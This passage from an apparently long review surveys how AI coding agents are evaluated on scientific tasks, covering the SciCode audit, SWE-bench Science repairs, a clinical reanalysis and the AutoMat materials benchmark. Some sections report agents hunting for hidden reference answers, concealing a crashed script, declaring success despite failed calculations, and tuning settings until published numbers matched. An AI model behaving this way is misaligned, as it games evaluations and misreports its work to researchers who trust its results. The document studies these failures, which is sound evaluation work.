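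Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory. They never ran Fable or Astra as a single agent, so the split can only be compared with single-pass programs, which had a pass^3 of 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. Part of the gain may come from running and revising code, which a single agent can also do. The researchers also designed the split after studying failures on these same 17 tasks, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

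The separate tester helped little on the hardest problems. On the plate-bending task without helper functions, Astra succeeded in three of five runs both in a single pass and with a tester, while Fable failed all five in both settings. Nearly all the improvement over Astra's single-pass results came from tasks Astra could already solve some of the time. A tester seems to make a capable coder more consistent, but it cannot supply a method the coder lacks.

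### Repairs to existing scientific software

Researchers also have to maintain large programs that other people wrote. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 119 repair tasks from 98 open-source code repositories in 20 fields. On average, the code for a task has about 80,600 lines and the reference repair adds 118. The agent gets a description of the problem and some public tests. After it submits a repair, the evaluator runs private tests with different data, conditions or formats. In one task, solar energy software must give the same result for the same moment however the user writes the time. A repair that handled only the time format in the public test would fail.

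The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed all private tests on 47.9% of the tasks. Newer models probably do better, but the gap between public and private test results is more informative than the ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed every public test on every task, yet 69 of its 119 repairs failed at least one private test. A researcher with only the public tests would have accepted all 69. Many of these repairs were partly right, since DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 73% of the private tests on an average task. But a single remaining fault can corrupt a scientific result, so it makes sense to count only complete repairs as successes.

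Xu and colleagues assigned each failure to one of four mechanisms. Across the eight agents, 33% of the 639 failures were incomplete repairs, in which the agent fixed one part of the software but not the parts that depend on it. In 28%, the agent got the science wrong, such as the definition of a quantity. In 24%, the repair was too narrow: it worked for the case the agent had seen but not for others that follow the same principle. In the remaining 15%, the agent removed a symptom without finding its cause. Incomplete and narrow repairs are hard to tell apart, because a repair that fails in an unfamiliar case could be either. That may be why DeepSeek V4 Flash has 48 incomplete repairs and 6 narrow ones, while DeepSeek V4 Pro has 19 and 23.

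Xu and colleagues tested whether supplying scientific knowledge helps agents by adding or removing scientific explanations, equations and expert advice on 91 tasks, while leaving the software and tests the same. With the extra information, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 21 tasks instead of 15, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 instead of 33. They suggest that guidance can supply a missing constraint but can also lead an agent to settle too early on the suggested explanation. Chance could explain both results, so the experiment leaves open whether scientific guidance helps. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 8 tasks only with the information and 12 only without it. If the information had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 9 tasks only with the information and 3 only without it, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time.

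### What hidden tests leave out

Hidden tests are the best available way to measure how often an agent correctly carries out a calculation that someone else has fully specified, because comparing its answers with the reference answers is exact and repeatable.

Researchers often have to write the specification themselves, but in the finite element tasks the prompt already names the equations, the method and the order of the numbers in the output. An agent that did well on these tasks might still choose an unsuitable equation for a real structure, and the hidden tests would not show it. A high score also does not help a user recognise a wrong answer to a new problem. Comparing several runs may not reveal the error either, because runs that agree can all contain the same one.

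Hidden tests also limit which kinds of software are evaluated. *AInsteinBench* (2025), an earlier set of 244 tasks from six scientific codebases, includes only projects that already have good tests, and only tasks that run on a few processors. Its developers acknowledge that this leaves out long simulations, large parallel jobs and important research code with few tests. Agents may well do worse on such code, because they have less to check their work against.

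Keeping the answers secret can also be difficult. In preliminary runs by Hamdi and colleagues, some agents searched for the reference programs outside their workspace, so the researchers isolated OpenHands from those files. OpenHands still had internet access, and in some runs it downloaded material from the public repository of the earlier FEM-Bench. In repair tasks, the original repair is often public and may be in a model's training data. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a test on general Python software, found that three Claude models could reproduce 14–19% of sampled code changes almost word for word. The models did not do measurably better on the software they had memorised, although the study was too small to rule out an effect.

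A verdict is only as good as the reference answer and the test built around it. Experts reviewed every task in *AInsteinBench*, but the paper still calls tests "imperfect scientific oracles". One test limited the number of iterations so strictly that it rejected valid repairs. In another task, a molecular simulation lacked an energy term, so its results changed with a numerical setting that should have had no effect. The existing tests could not distinguish this fault from ordinary numerical error, and exposing it required a finer grid and tighter tolerances.

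## When the reference answers are wrong: the audit of SciCode

SciCode is a benchmark that scientists assembled in 2024 from their own research code. Its faulty reference answers made models look much less capable than they were. An audit in August 2026 found that a correct solution could be marked wrong on nine in ten of its test problems.

### How SciCode works

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) contains 80 problems from 16 fields of natural science and mathematics, mostly drawn from scripts that scientists used in their daily work. Each problem is split into several subproblems, 338 in all, and the model writes one Python function for each. In a problem on magnetism, the model writes functions for the energy of a single atom's spin, the energy of the whole lattice and the rule for flipping a spin. It then writes a final function that finds the temperature at which the magnetism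 disappears.

Later functions build on earlier ones. In the standard setup, the model has to use its own earlier code and gets no help with the theory. Evaluators can add a background text in which scientists explain the relevant formulas. Hidden tests usually compare each function's output with a stored reference answer from the scientists' program. A main problem counts as solved only if all its subproblems pass.

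Tian and colleagues set aside 65 of the main problems for testing. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 26.0% of the subproblems but solved only three of the 65 main problems (4.6%). With the background text, it solved 12.3%.

Each problem had gone through three rounds of review. At least two scientists from its field checked it, then a scientist from another field checked that the instructions were clear. Finally, scientists studied GPT-4's errors on the subproblems and revised the numerical tests to stop them from accepting wrong code. They were less likely to notice tests that rejected correct code, because models failed so often that another failure gave little reason to suspect the test. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, passed only 22.9% of the subproblems.

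Two years later, the scores were close together. In July 2026, on the main public leaderboard, which includes the background text, Claude Fable 5 passed 60% of subproblems, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 59%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 56%, the same as its predecessor. Either scientific coding had become much harder to improve, or the benchmark was flawed.

### What the auditors found

In *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked all 65 test problems. For each problem, one expert ran the reference program against its own tests, looked for defects and corrected them. A second expert then tried to reproduce each defect and refute the correction.

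Hu and colleagues found 263 defects, of which 192 could make the benchmark reject a correct solution. Another 62 had no effect on scores, and 8 made a test too lenient. The last defect was an entire problem, on focusing a laser beam. Its instructions allowed more than one answer, and no method could reproduce its reference answer. They dropped the problem, which left 64 problems with 287 scored subproblems.

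The 192 defects affect 155 of those subproblems and 58 of the main problems. A model that passed every unaffected subproblem and failed every affected one would score 46% on subproblems and 9% on main problems. The weakest of the twelve models in the audit had almost exactly these scores on the original benchmark.

The auditors judged that 150 of the 192 (78%) take specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics to detect. Anyone can see that a physical constant is missing its leading digits, as happened in several problems, but finding a wrong sign in a recurrence formula requires redoing the derivation. A general review of benchmarks is unlikely to include that step. MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, rated SciCode 5 out of 5 for its dataset and 4 out of 5 for its specification.

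### Kinds of defect

The most common scientific defect, with 77 cases, is that the reference answer depends on a convention the instructions don't state. One problem asks for the QR factorisation of a matrix, which writes it as the product of Q, whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length one, and R, which has only zeros below its diagonal. Flipping the sign of Q's last column and of R's last diagonal entry leaves the product unchanged, so both versions are correct. In one test, the reference answer had −1.498 for that entry of R. A program that stopped one step earlier, which the instructions allowed, got +1.498 and failed. Whoever wrote the reference program would be unlikely to notice the problem, because the tests compare answers with that program's own output.

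In 33 cases the auditors found a wrong formula, label or reference answer. One problem about light beams uses coefficients that describe how a wave looks after the coordinate axes rotate. The formula in the background text had −2 where +2 was correct. With the wrong sign, rotating the axes changes the total strength of the wave, which should stay the same. The stored answers came from the wrong formula, so a model that copied it had a better chance of passing than one that corrected it. Hu and colleagues file all 33 cases under "wrong gold", their term for a wrong reference answer, but some are errors in the instructions only. In a problem on neutron stars, the text said that mass grows with radius in proportion to r³ when it should be r², but the reference program apparently used r².

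Thirteen tolerances were too tight. In a problem on layers of electrons, a numerical result had to match an exact formula to within a relative difference of 10^-15. No realistic program could meet this, because the calculation uses a 101-layer model and rounding alone produces differences of around 10^-13. The auditors describe the tolerance as below double precision, the usual format for scientific numbers, but it is about four and a half times the smallest relative step that the format can represent near 1. The corrected test allows a difference of 10^-8.

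Another 22 tests mostly depended on one sequence of random numbers or one exact computing scheme. In a simulation of the helium atom, imaginary particles move at random, and their average energy approaches the energy of the atom's lowest state. The original tests fixed the starting point of the random-number generator and compared the whole series of energies with a stored one. A correct program that drew its random numbers in a different order would fail because it would produce a different series, even though the long-run average would be the same. The corrected test requires only that the average lie within 0.05 hartree (the atomic unit of energy) of the known value, −2.9037.

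Some tests rejected answers that were more accurate than the reference. In a problem on the quantum harmonic oscillator, the program tries a list of energies and looks for those at which the solution changes shape. The reference program stored the first trial energy after the change, 1.0289, although the exact value is 1, so a program that refined the estimate failed the test.

Reference answers can also go out of date. For five subproblems, the unchanged reference code gave different numbers with newer software libraries. On four of these, all four models that the auditors checked in detail failed against the stored values but passed against the new ones. The auditors did not count these cases among the defects.

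The lenient tests are few, but they would hide real silent failures. One function was supposed to compute the curvature of a hydrogen atom's wavefunction, but every test set the wavefunction to zero at the point in question, so the correct answer was always zero, whatever the physics. In a problem on light absorption in a semiconductor, the correct values were so small that a function that always returned zero passed. The audit's log lists that test among those that reject correct code, which suggests the figure of 192 is not exact.

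### Scores before and after

Hu and colleagues ran twelve models on the original and the corrected version of the same 64 problems, in both cases with the background text and a single attempt:

| Model | Subproblems passed | Main problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% → 98.3% | 23.4% → 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% → 95.1% | 20.3% → 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% → 97.2% | 17.2% → 87.5% |
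| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.6% → 92.0% | 18.8% → 84.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% → 89.5% | 23.4% → 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% → 89.9% | 26.6% → 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% → 92.3% | 25.0% → 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 50.2% → 90.2% | 17.2% → 78.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.9% → 91.3% | 23.4% → 76.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% → 89.2% | 21.9% → 76.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% → 84.3% | 15.6% → 70.3% |
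| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3% → 83.7% | 9.4% → 68.8% |

Subproblem scores rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, and main-problem scores rose from 9–27% to 69–92%. The corrected scores of the two DeepSeek Preview models are averages of three runs.

Main-problem scores rose more than subproblem scores because of the all-or-nothing rule. A main problem has about 4.5 subproblems on average. If a model passes each one with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the main problem with probability p^4.5, which is about 0.10 for p = 0.6 and 0.79 for p = 0.95. The rule also magnifies false rejections. If the tests wrongly rejected one in ten of a perfect model's subproblem solutions, the model would get credit for only about 62% of the main problems.

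The real scores are mostly higher than this formula predicts. Kimi K3 passed 60.3% of the original subproblems and solved 21.9% of the main problems, about twice the prediction. GPT-5.5 passed 95.1% of the corrected subproblems and solved 90.6% of the main problems, compared with the predicted 80%. One reason is that the problems differ in length. With p = 0.6, a problem with one subproblem and another with eight have an average success rate of 31%, even though their average length is also 4.5. Failures probably also cluster within problems, since an error in an early function can make several later ones fail.

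The ranking within the table deserves little weight. One main problem is worth 1.6 points, so GPT-5.6 Sol leads GPT-5.5 by a single problem. Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first in main problems on the original benchmark to sixth on the corrected one, but it had also led by a single problem.

### Did the corrections make the problems easier?

The corrections changed both the grading and the instructions, but only the new instructions could have made the problems easier. To separate the two effects, Hu and colleagues used the corrected tests to regrade the code that models had written for the original benchmark. GPT-5.5's old code passed 200 subproblems instead of 160, and solved 25 main problems instead of 13. When GPT-5.5 wrote new code from the corrected instructions, it passed 273 subproblems and solved 58 main problems. Across the four models with a full comparison, the new grading alone accounted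 for 20–35% of the gain in subproblems passed.

This share is probably too low, because in 16 subproblems the auditors had changed how the function is called or what it returns, so old code could fail for technical reasons alone. Still, most of the gain came only when models saw the new instructions. Chance differences between two runs cannot explain the gain, because all twelve models gained at least 29 points.

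Hu and colleagues reply that they added only what each problem needed to have a definite answer, "without reducing the scientific difficulty of the problems". This is convincing for many of the additions. Specifying whether to count from 0 or 1, or supplying the missing digits of Planck's constant, does none of the scientific work for the model.

Other additions are harder to defend. In a problem on graphene, the corrected instructions state which atoms an electron can hop between and give the formula for adding up the hops. In a fluid simulation, they supply the formulas that correct the energy for distant particles. One might expect a specialist to know both. In a problem on pattern formation, they spell out the update for each time step, while the original described the method only in general terms.

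Two sound numerical schemes give slightly different numbers, so a test that compares them with one stored result has to specify the scheme. But the auditors also used another kind of repair. In a problem on Maxwell's equations, they replaced the stored result with a much more accurate solution and set the tolerance so that any good scheme would pass, which leaves the choice of method to the model. Had they done this more often, the corrected scores might be somewhat lower and would better reflect scientific judgment.

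The audit also had no outside reviewers, as its authors acknowledge. The second expert confirmed or rejected the first one's findings instead of examining the problems afresh, so the audit doesn't measure how often two experts would independently find the same defects. The auditors had no part in building SciCode, but reporting more defects makes their paper more striking.

Some outside evidence supports the audit. SciCode's public issue tracker already contained complaints about overly strict tolerances and reference programs that failed their own tests. Dong used SciCode to test an AI code auditor and read 20 of its objections to programs that had passed. Some pointed to contradictions in SciCode's instructions, others to tests too weak to tell different outputs apart. Hu and colleagues have also published every change with its reason, so other specialists can check the sign errors and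 impossible tolerances. Those are the audit's firmest findings. The exact size of the gain is less certain because it depends on how much help the new instructions give.

### What remains hard

Without the background text, the models do worse even on the corrected problems. The share of subproblems GPT-5.5 solves falls from 95.1% to 82.6%, and its share of main problems falls from 90.6% to 65.6%. Gemini 3.5 Flash falls from 87.5% to 51.6% on main problems. The five models tested both ways lose 10–22 points on subproblems and 20–36 on main problems. Tian and colleagues considered testing without the background text closest to real use, since scientists seldom give a model a summary of the theory.

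Hu and colleagues examined 31 subproblems that at least two of three models failed without the background and passed with it. They describe four causes and give an example of each, but they don't give counts.

One problem requires a long derivation, from the forces between tiny particles held in place by laser light to an equation for their vibrations. Claude Opus 4.8 left out the stiffness of the optical trap, GPT-5.5 left out a shift in frequency, and Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled the stiffness.

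The prompt for a finite element problem about a substance carried along by a flow includes an unusual version of the equations and an instruction to use it. All three models used the standard textbook version instead, and their responses did not mention the change. They used the stated version when the background text repeated it at the step where it was needed.

**Specialised facts.** When light bounces straight back from a material, it transfers twice its own momentum. The models used its momentum once.

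In a simulation of particles at constant temperature, the models chose the correct method but made small bookkeeping errors, such as halving a time step twice.

Of these errors, the textbook error is the most troubling for researchers, who often depart from the standard method on purpose. It is also hard to catch by comparing models' answers. In the finite element problem, all three models made the same kind of substitution, and a researcher could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation. In the laser problem, by contrast, the models produced three different equations, so comparing them would reveal that at least two were wrong.

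### The response, and what to make of older scores

Tian and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the audit, but Artificial Analysis, which runs the leaderboard, did change how it used SciCode. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company raised the time limit for each program from 60 to 300 seconds in September 2026 and regraded all models, because slow but correct code had been failing, another source of false rejections. In October it dropped SciCode from its main index. The version history gives no reason, so it is unclear whether the audit played a part. In the same update, the company switched to a new version of CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, after CritPt's own creators had corrected errors and incomplete instructions.

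Low scores on the original SciCode are therefore poor evidence that AI-written scientific code is unreliable. A score of 60% in 2026 did not mean that 40% of the functions were wrong. Models were much weaker in 2024, when the score was 4.6%, but Hu and colleagues did not run those models on the corrected problems, so nobody knows how many of their failures were real errors. A study that uses either score to calculate a rate of silent failure counts an unknown number of correct programs as errors.

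The same faults affect research that treats SciCode's verdicts as the truth. Dong took 81 programs that had failed SciCode's tests and measured how many an AI auditor would flag. Dong acknowledges that some of those programs may have been correct, in which case rightly passing them would have lowered the auditor's score. Other expert baselines have similar weaknesses. A clinical reference analysis turned out to have flaws of its own, and expert graders can disagree with each other.

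The corrected scores are also limited because they come mostly from single attempts, with the theory supplied and the conventions spelled out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.2%, failing 5 of 64 problems. With so few failures left, each remaining error in a reference answer matters more, and someone has to redo the science in those five cases to find out whether the model or the benchmark is wrong.

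## Repeating published analyses with the original authors' results as the standard

A published study with open data provides its own expert baseline. Evaluators can give an agent the data, ask it to repeat the analysis and compare its results with the paper's. In the terms Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) use for social science, this tests reproducibility because the data stay the same, while replication would require new data. They point out that it takes hundreds of trained researchers to do this work for a negligible fraction of the literature, so a reliable agent would be very useful.

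Repeating a published analysis is closer to ordinary research than SciCode's tasks are, where the model writes one function at a time. The agent has to decide which cases to include, which variables to use and how to model them. But the original analysis is rarely the only reasonable one, and it can contain mistakes, as SciCode's reference answers did.

### A clinical study as the reference

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a study of 7,802 eyes with a form of macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The patients had received injections at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London between 2008 and 2020. The original authors had released the data and their analysis script.

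The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February 2026. It worked from three kinds of prompt. With the first, it received only the data and had to propose research questions. With the second, it also received the aim, given as three outcome definitions from the original abstract, and had to write and carry out an analysis plan. With the third, it received a detailed plan that Wu and colleagues had drafted from the original methods section. The agent never received the paper or the script.

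Wu and colleagues ran each of three prompts three times in each of three modes, for a total of 27 runs. In Chat mode the agent cannot run scripts by itself, in Code mode it writes and runs them, and in Cowork mode it also chooses the programming language and the approach. Of the 18 runs that called for an analysis, 17 produced one.

The main outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. At any moment some eyes have not yet reached 70 letters, and the hazard is the rate at which they are reaching it. The original study used a Cox model, which assumes that each variable multiplies the hazard by a constant factor:

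h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard when x is zero, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio for a one-unit increase in x. The original hazard ratio for five more letters of starting vision was 1.434, so an eye that started with five more letters reached 70 letters at a 43% higher rate.

The original study also reported a concordance of 0.749. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of eyes in which the eye the model ranks higher reaches the outcome first. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

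| Analysis | Eyes included | Injection count in the model | Hazard ratio per five letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 5,978 | No | 1.434 |
| Aim only, five Chat and Code runs | 5,794 | In four of the five | About 1.44 (reported as 1.075 per letter) |
| Aim only, remaining Chat run | 5,794 | Script crashed | None |
| Aim only, Cowork run 1 | 5,978 | No | 1.427 |
| Aim only, Cowork run 2 | 5,978 | Yes | 1.329 |
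| Aim only, Cowork run 3 | 5,794 | Yes | 1.427 |
| Plan supplied, four runs | 5,978 | Yes | 1.430–1.436 |
| Plan supplied, three runs | 5,978 | Yes | 1.219–1.264 |
| Plan supplied, Cowork run 2 | 5,809 | Yes | 1.261 |

Eleven of the agent's 16 hazard ratios are within about half a percent of the original. But only one of those 11 runs also analysed the same eyes and left out the injection count, as the original did. An evaluator who compared only the hazard ratios would have passed the ten analyses that differed from the original.

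### From a line of code to a clinical conclusion

All six Chat and Code runs that started from the aim alone dropped the same 184 eyes. The agent used a strict inequality, such as < where the original had ≤, which excluded every case exactly on the boundary. The error was almost undetectable from the results, because the median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years with or without those eyes, and the five runs that didn't crash also matched the original concordance.

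Rerunning the agent would not have helped. One Cowork run lost 184 eyes too, so a majority vote among the nine runs would have chosen the wrong group of patients. Repetition catches errors that occur independently. If each run has a 30% chance of error, three runs all go wrong only 2.7% of the time (0.3³) when the errors are independent, but up to 30% of the time when they come from a shared habit.

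How much of this was the agent's fault is debatable. The prompt gave the outcomes but not the exact eligibility rules, so the boundary may have been an unstated convention like those in SciCode. When the supplied plan stated the rules, seven of the eight completed runs included the right number of eyes.

In another error, all eight completed runs included the number of injections in the Cox model, despite the instruction in the supplied plan to leave it out and the reason given there. An eye receives more injections the longer treatment continues, so the count partly reflects how long the eye has gone without reaching the outcome, and including it can distort the other estimates. In the worst case, the hazard ratio fell from 1.434 to 1.219, reducing the apparent benefit of five extra letters from 43% to 22%.

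Four of those eight runs still got the hazard ratio right, and Wu and colleagues don't explain why the same mistake didn't make those results wrong too. They also describe the mistake in two ways. In the text, they say that the plan excluded the variable, but in a note to the results table, they call it a required variable that the agent failed to treat as changing over time. The runs clearly departed from the original model, but it's less clear that the injection count alone explains the low hazard ratios.

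The third error led to a false clinical statement. To handle variables that change over time, analysts split each eye's follow-up into intervals and give each interval its own row. In one Cowork run, the agent wrote the analysis in Python instead of R and split the follow-up far too finely, into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. The concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra rows but don't explain the mechanism. The program may have compared rows as if they were separate eyes, with the injection count distinguishing early rows from late ones.

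A reader who saw only the output would probably have taken 0.867 as a sign of a better model. In the same run, the AI also reversed another result, reporting that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time. It called this paradoxical and offered an explanation. A clinician would probably have questioned the claim, but finding the cause of the error required reading the code.

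Agents in other fields also fail to act on warning signs. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents often plotted their intermediate results, but these checks failed more often than they led to an improvement. Agents sometimes missed the problem in the image and sometimes saw it but dismissed it.

### Good plans and nonstandard units

The agent chose a suitable statistical method in all nine of its own plans, but the two best plans led to some of the worst code. One called for treating vision as a continuous quantity in steps of five letters. The script sorted vision into categories instead, and crashed. The agent then reported results from a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash. The other plan excluded the injection count, but the agent's code included it and gave a hazard ratio of 1.329. The least specific plan led to the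 only analysis that matched the original on all three columns of the table.

The nine plans show that approving a plan doesn't replace comparing it with the code line by line. They are too few to show that planning and coding skill are unrelated, and Wu and colleagues don't claim this.

A difference from the published number can also be harmless. Five runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 where the original had 1.434, because they measured vision in single letters. In a Cox model the factors multiply, so five letters give 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.44. Wu and colleagues fairly criticise the unit, since clinicians normally use steps of five letters, but the estimate is correct. An automatic test with a fixed tolerance would have rejected all five runs.

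Other differences are harder to classify, because two competent analysts can prepare the same data differently, choose different models and reach different conclusions without either making an error. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* describes a benchmark in development that will test whether agents' choices in such cases are consistent, justified and transparent, and whether their results vary as much as those of human analysts. An earlier benchmark from the same project, ReplicatorBench, requires agents to register a plan before they run the analysis, so a reader can at least see where the analysis departs from the plan.

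### Flaws in the original analysis

Wu and colleagues also checked the original study's Cox model, which assumes that each hazard ratio stays constant over time. They found that the ratios for several important variables, including starting vision, did not. The figure of 1.434 therefore averages over an effect that changed during follow-up. The script also did not account for some patients contributing both eyes. A person's two eyes tend to have similar outcomes, so treating them as independent usually makes the results look more certain than they are.

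The agent repeated both faults. None of its original runs tested the constant-ratio assumption, and only one mentioned it. When Wu and colleagues later asked for such checks, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs, so it was able to do them but did not do so unprompted.

A better analysis would not have scored higher in a comparison with the published hazard ratio of 1.434. Accounting for paired eyes in the usual way widens the margin of error but leaves the hazard ratio unchanged. Letting the ratio vary over time produces several values, none of which has to match the published one.

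The flaws also make one of the agent's more serious mistakes harder to judge. One Cowork run concluded that the drug aflibercept helped eyes reach 70 letters sooner, whereas the original study found no difference between drugs on this outcome. Wu and colleagues count the conclusion as a false claim, and it probably is. But the original study is not strong evidence on this point either, because the choice of drug overlapped with the period of treatment, which makes their effects hard to separate.

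The people who judged the runs were not independent experts. Two of the authors, Fu and Keane, had also written the original study. A researcher with six years of experience in clinical data analysis checked the agent's code and results, and the author who did the original analysis confirmed the findings. That author knows about choices that the published methods leave out, which helps to trace a discrepancy to a line of code, but also has an interest in treating the original analysis as correct. To the team's credit, they published the flaws in their own earlier work.

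Another concern is that the study may have been in the model's training data. When prompted without any files, the model could give the published number of eyes and the hazard ratio of 1.43, possibly with the help of web search, but not the data's variable names or the script's code. Its runs produced 5,794 eyes and, in one case, a hazard ratio of 1.329, so it was evidently calculating its results rather than repeating the published ones. It also never used the figures it could recall to catch its own errors.

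Memory may matter more in *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark that asks agents to reconstruct images from scientific measurements. Average success was 21–43% on tasks from papers published before 2000 and at most 17% on later ones. Models have probably seen more text about the older methods, but the newer tasks also need much longer programs, so memory is only part of the explanation.

The clinical study covers one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned, so it is better evidence of how errors arise and spread than of how often they occur.

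### Claims from materials science

AutoMat, a larger test from May 2026, covers computational materials science, where repeating a result can take days of simulation. Huang, Cao and colleagues describe it in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026). They worked with seven doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to choose 85 claims from ten papers. The students and postdocs also wrote out the steps of a correct reproduction, which the agents could not see. Each agent received a claim, the paper it came from and, in some cases, code or data from the original study. It had up to 72 hours to produce evidence for or against the claim.

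An AI grader compared each attempt with those steps and scored it from 1 to 5, counting 4 or more as success. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness succeeded on 53% of the claims and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex on 23%. Three other combinations fell in between. These models date from early 2026, and current ones would probably score higher.

Success rates depended heavily on what the agent had to work with. When it had to reconstruct the procedure from the paper, the rate was close to zero for every system except Opus 4.6. When it had the original code, data or trained models, the rate was 37–71%. When it already had the simulation results and only had to interpret them, the rate was just 36–45%.

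The most common cause of failure was an incomplete procedure, which affected 41–66% of runs depending on the system. The agent departed from the required method in 19–32% of runs and had technical problems, such as missing software or too little memory, in 14–40%. A run could have more than one of these causes.

Many of these failures were visible to the user, who would lose time but not get a false result. In one case, the agent had to simulate an extra bromine atom moving through a crystal, but the supplied files described a missing atom instead. The agent noticed the mismatch and gave up after less than nine minutes, without building the files it needed. In another, it assumed that three data files had the same version number, failed to download two of them and concluded that they did not exist.

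Other runs were more dangerous. In 7–21% the agent was overconfident, for example declaring success despite a large numerical error or a failed calculation. In 5–22% it reasoned in a circle, copying values from the paper or adjusting settings until it got the published number. Circular reasoning is a particular risk in this design because the claim often includes the number the agent is trying to reproduce.

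To calibrate the AI grader, Huang and colleagues had experts score 40 of the runs. The experts saw the files and logs but not the agent's final answer, its self-assessment or the AI grade. The expert and AI scores were identical in 31 cases. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large differences more, was 0.69 out of 1.

The AI grader and the experts agreed more closely on whether a run succeeded, which determines the success rate. The experts counted 15 of the 40 runs as successes, and the grader accepted 13 of those and none of the others. Most of the large disagreements were about failed runs, five of which the grader scored 1 and the experts scored 3. So the grader probably makes agents look slightly worse than the experts would.

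As with the clinical data, each expert in the calibration had written the study in question. Only one expert scored each run, so the calibration cannot show how often two experts would disagree. The causes of failure are also less certain than the success rates. In a separate check of 73 runs, the grader and the experts chose exactly the same set of causes less than half the time.

With guidance from the original authors, Huang and colleagues selected only claims they believed to be reproducible, but did not independently repeat every result. AutoMat therefore can't show whether an agent would recognise when a published claim is wrong.

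### The right number from the wrong method

In one AutoMat run that counted as a success, the agent matched a published result without reproducing it. The claim was that a neural network predicted the structure of metal alloys with an accuracy of about 0.89 for temperatures between 1,250 and 1,450. The data contained 35 unlabelled columns of rescaled numbers. The last column held temperature, and the correct range in it was about 0.384 to 0.576.

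The agent picked column 18 instead. It tried several ranges, kept the one whose accuracy came closest to the published figure, and reported 0.8894. The model and the accuracy formula were correct, but the result was for the wrong set of alloys. The grader gave full marks for accuracy, a 2 for scientific rigour and a 4 overall.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a similar case. An agent generated artificial signals from a different formula for each class, added noise, and trained a network to tell the classes apart. It then fitted the same type of formula to the noisy signals. The fit recovered the settings that defined each class, which nearly revealed the class itself. Accuracy rose by 28.8 percentage points at this step, exactly as in the published paper, and the agent took the match as confirmation.

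This is a form of data leakage, which *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines as the use of information during model development that would not be available for the real prediction. Leakage commonly occurs when a dataset has several records per patient and some end up in the training data and others in the test data. The same can happen with data from a patient's two eyes.

Leakage raises the score because the test becomes too easy. Suppose a model is right for 70% of new patients, but a fifth of the test patients also appear in the training data and the model has memorised them. Its measured accuracy is

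0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%.

A better model that is tested without leakage and gets 74% of new patients right would look worse than the leaky one. An agent that tries many versions and keeps the highest-scoring one will therefore tend to keep the leak.

This seems to be common. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries, covers an October 2026 study of 220 data science tasks. According to these summaries, most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation, even with stronger models and more complex harnesses. Leakage was also associated with higher reported accuracy. The summaries give no figures for how common or large the effect was, so they support only its direction.

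Experiments suggest that some kinds of data leakage inflate accuracy much more than others. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) introduced five kinds of leakage into eight datasets. Three kinds raised apparent accuracy by about 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points on average, while leaks from routine data preparation had almost no effect. A count of solutions with "at least one failure" could therefore include many whose failures hardly changed the result.

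In other cases the effect is large. *LeakBench* (2026) tests programs that build models to predict patients' outcomes, where some of the available variables leak information that a doctor would not yet have. In one comparison, removing those variables cut the score from 0.28 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The programs that selected variables for accuracy chose the leaking ones, as did all four small language models tested, though the larger of the four chose fewer.

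The published analysis can also contain a data leak. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* counts about 650 affected papers across the sciences and calls this a vast underestimate. If an evaluator uses such a paper as the reference, an agent that repeats the leak matches it, while one that avoids the leak gets a lower score and appears to have failed.

Some checks need no published answer. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) proposes altering the data in reasonable ways to test whether an agent can still tell a real pattern from noise. In a simple version, an evaluator shuffles the outcomes at random, so that nothing remains to predict, and reruns the whole analysis. Accuracy well above chance then points to a leak, such as the agent choosing its variables using the test data. The check would miss a variable recorded after the outcome,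 because shuffling breaks that link too. Finding that kind of leak takes someone who knows when each measurement was made.

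## Blinded tasks set by outside scientists

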